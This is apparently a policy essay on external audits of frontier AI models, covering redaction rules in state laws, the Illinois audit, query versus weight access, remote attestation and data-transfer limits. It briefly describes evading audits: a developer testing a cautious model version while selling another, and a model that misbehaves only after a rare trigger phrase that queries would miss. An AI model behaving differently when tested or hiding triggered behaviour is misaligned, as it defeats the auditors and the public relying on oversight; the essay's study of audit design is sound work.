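|---|---|
| We remove dangerous biology from our training data with a filter trained on 40,000 papers that our staff labelled. | We remove dangerous biology from our training data with a filter. [Details of the filter removed: trade secret.] |
| A model gets our strictest protections if it answers 60 per cent of our weapons questions correctly. | A model gets our strictest protections if it reaches a set score on our weapons questions. [Score removed: public safety.] |
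| Eleven employees can copy the weights, each using a hardware key. | A small number of employees can copy the weights. [Number and method removed: cybersecurity.] |

The first and third redactions are easy to defend, because a competitor could use the filter and knowing how many employees to target could help a thief. The second is doubtful. Knowing the score would hardly help anyone build a weapon, but without it a reader cannot tell whether the developer acts at 60 per cent or waits until 95.

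In California and New York, the developer itself decides what to remove from the published version. Neither law provides for anyone to compare that version with the full text, though the attorney general could presumably ask for the full text in a lawsuit. The laws also set no limit on how much a developer may remove, whereas the Copyright Office's 1989 rule requires an owner who blocks out source code to leave more visible than hidden.

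Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under SB 53. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg Law that the companies SB 53 covers were already doing most of what the law requires, so disputes may be more likely over individual passages than over whether to publish a framework.

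### The Illinois audit

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. An earlier version of the Illinois bill set fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to get the audit and up to $3 million for a later one.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. One rule allows only necessary redactions, so an auditor who read the invented framework in full could object to the missing score.

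The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, keep them confidential, and take no notes or copies. The auditor must still write a report describing any material departures from the law, the developer's internal controls, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send the same version to the state. Officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a redacted version. But the law exempts unredacted copies from public records requests, so its drafters apparently thought the state might obtain some, perhaps in an investigation.

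The EU's AI Act gives officials the most access, while Illinois gives the most access to a private auditor. A developer may find an auditor less threatening than a regulator that can fine it. For the public, the Illinois arrangement depends more on the auditor's independence, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

It is unclear whether an auditor may test the model. SB 315's audit rules do not mention weights or access to the model, and the developer's right to restrict note-taking and copying suggests that the drafters had documents in mind. An auditor could argue that the developer must comply with its own framework. If the developer promises in that framework that a model will refuse to help with cyberattacks, testing those refusals may be "reasonably necessary" to check the promise.

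The Illinois law does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe, so a developer that carefully followed a weak framework would probably pass. The first audits may also have little to examine, because the framework and audit duties start on the same day. A federal law could replace the Illinois rules only if it required equivalent audits. California and New York let federal rules replace only their incident reporting rules.

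### Sending the model questions

An auditor who can only query a model can measure how it responds to particular requests, such as how often it refuses to explain a cyberattack. These results are weaker evidence of what the model could do without its safeguards. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* therefore argues that auditors often need a version of the model without safeguards. Developers have reason to protect that version carefully, because it would do more harm if it leaked.

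Auditors also benefit from seeing the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a yes-or-no question 2 per cent of the time. An auditor who asks it 100 times has a 13 per cent chance of never seeing that answer:

`0.98^100 ≈ 0.13`

An auditor who can see the probabilities can find the 2 per cent with a single query. But developers may resist sharing the probabilities, because outsiders can use them to infer details of a model's architecture.

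An auditor who can only query a model also can't be sure which version is answering. A developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more helpful one. *Ensuring mutual privacy* suggests giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, although the auditor would still need a way to check that the identifier was genuine.

### Examining weights and internal activity

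With the weights, an auditor can retrain the model, measure its activity while it answers, and calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely. An auditor who can only query the model has to search for such prompts by trial and error.

One recent experiment suggests that auditors do not always need a model's weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit small networks (105 to 38,401 weights) that predicted deaths among simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage. They planted a hidden relationship in only some of the networks, such as a risk that rose when a laboratory value passed 6.

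Astra did best when it could run calculations. It found the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks that did not. Seeing the weights as well as a network's predictions did not improve its results. When it could not run calculations and had to read the weights directly, it succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but at 3,457 weights it found one kind of relationship in only one run out of three.

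The result is good evidence for small prediction models. These networks had at most 20 inputs, and each planted relationship affected a wide range of patients, so an auditor could find it by varying the inputs systematically. A language model has far more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 words. If a model misbehaved only after one rare phrase, an auditor sending queries would probably never find the phrase. Liu and Yang limit their conclusion to the networks they tested.

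### Reading documents and interviewing staff

The same experiment shows why an auditor may need more than the model. Liu and Yang trained one network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, to imitate a place where families take dying patients home. Using the calculator, Astra identified the group whose risk was wrong in all six runs.

Tests alone could not have explained the error, because the network's predictions would look much the same if older women farmers really did survive more often. The auditor would need to see how the hospital recorded deaths, or ask someone who worked there.

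Access to training data also helps auditors interpret good results. *Ensuring mutual privacy* gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing looked impressive, but the model's training data may have contained many similar ones. An auditor who can only ask whether a particular item is in a dataset can check for one copyrighted book, but cannot explore the dataset for harmful material that nobody has thought to ask about.

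Auditors can learn from documents and staff whether a developer tested a model before or after deciding to release it, who approved the release, and whether anyone objected. The Illinois audit mostly concerns questions like these. An auditor who relied only on documents would have to trust the developer's account of how the model behaves, so a good audit would combine documents with queries to the model and, in some cases, access to the weights.

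### Secure hardware

Some processors can set up a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The chip also calculates a hash of the software that starts there, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. An auditor can then check remotely what is running, in a process called remote attestation:

1. The auditor sends the chip a new random number.
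2. The chip returns a report containing the number and the hash, signed with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
3. The auditor checks the signature and the number, which rules out an old or forged report, and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies this to public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. An agency may want to hide the model and scoring rules so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them. In Bicakci's design, each score comes with a signed record of the model, rules and application used to produce it. An outside examiner can check the record without seeing the weights.

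A safety audit could use the same method. The developer's model and the auditor's questions would go into the sealed area, and only the scores would come out. If the developer also used attestation for the model it sells, the auditor could check that the two versions had the same hash.

The developer would not see the test questions either. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a semi-private set of questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy* attributes this to the difficulty of keeping questions secret from a developer that runs the model on its own servers.

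According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure cloud service already runs a language model in a sealed environment and publishes which versions it has approved. This shows that the hardware can run language models in ordinary use, but a thorough safety audit requires more. The auditor would have to put every planned test into the sealed environment, and could not easily follow up an unexpected result by examining the model's internals.

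Attestation also has a narrower purpose than an audit. It can prove that a particular model answered a particular question, but not that the answer was correct or the question worth asking. The auditor must still trust the chip's manufacturer.

Cryptography could reduce the need for that trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove that it had run a calculation correctly without revealing the model. Fully homomorphic encryption would let a computer process data without decrypting it. Bicakci considers both far too slow for large language models at present.

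### Supervised work on site

A simpler option is for the auditor to work on the developer's premises and machines, as Illinois lets developers require for reading documents. The auditor can change a test based on its results, and the weights stay with the developer.

But the developer controls the room, the software and the logs, so it may see the test questions. It could also present the wrong version of the model, unless the auditor has a hash to check it against. If the auditor may not take notes, others will struggle to check the findings later. A fair compromise would let the auditor keep its test questions, the results and the model's hash, none of which would help a thief reconstruct the weights.

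### How much more auditors should see

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that regulators should not accept trade secrecy claims at face value, because a company can use secrecy to hide bias or careless work. They propose disclosure in stages, starting with information that reveals no secret, such as an algorithm's error rates for different groups. If the pattern looked bad, the company would have to explain it or disclose more.

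This approach mainly concerns algorithms that make decisions about people, such as job applicants, but it could suit frontier models. A developer might first report how often outsiders got past its safeguards. A high rate would entitle the auditor to test the weights on the developer's machines. The approach works less well for catastrophic risks, because a developer may have no record of failures until the first serious one.

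Developers reply that wider access makes theft more likely. Their case is strong, and it applies to more than access to the weights, because someone with enough data on a model's internal activity might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

The risk is much smaller if the auditor tests the model on the developer's machines, where the developer can limit how fast data leaves. At 10 megabits a second, a 2-terabyte weight file would take more than 18 days to copy:

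`2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 = 16,000,000,000,000 bits`
`16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,600,000 seconds ≈ 18.5 days`

Test scores would take less than a second.

Limits on data transfer speed cannot protect a training method that fits on one page, yet SB 315 gives auditors a clearer right to documents describing such methods than to the model itself. Auditors cannot forget a method they have read about, and the law does not stop their firm from auditing a competitor the following year. It requires only that the audit report explain how the firm manages conflicts of interest.
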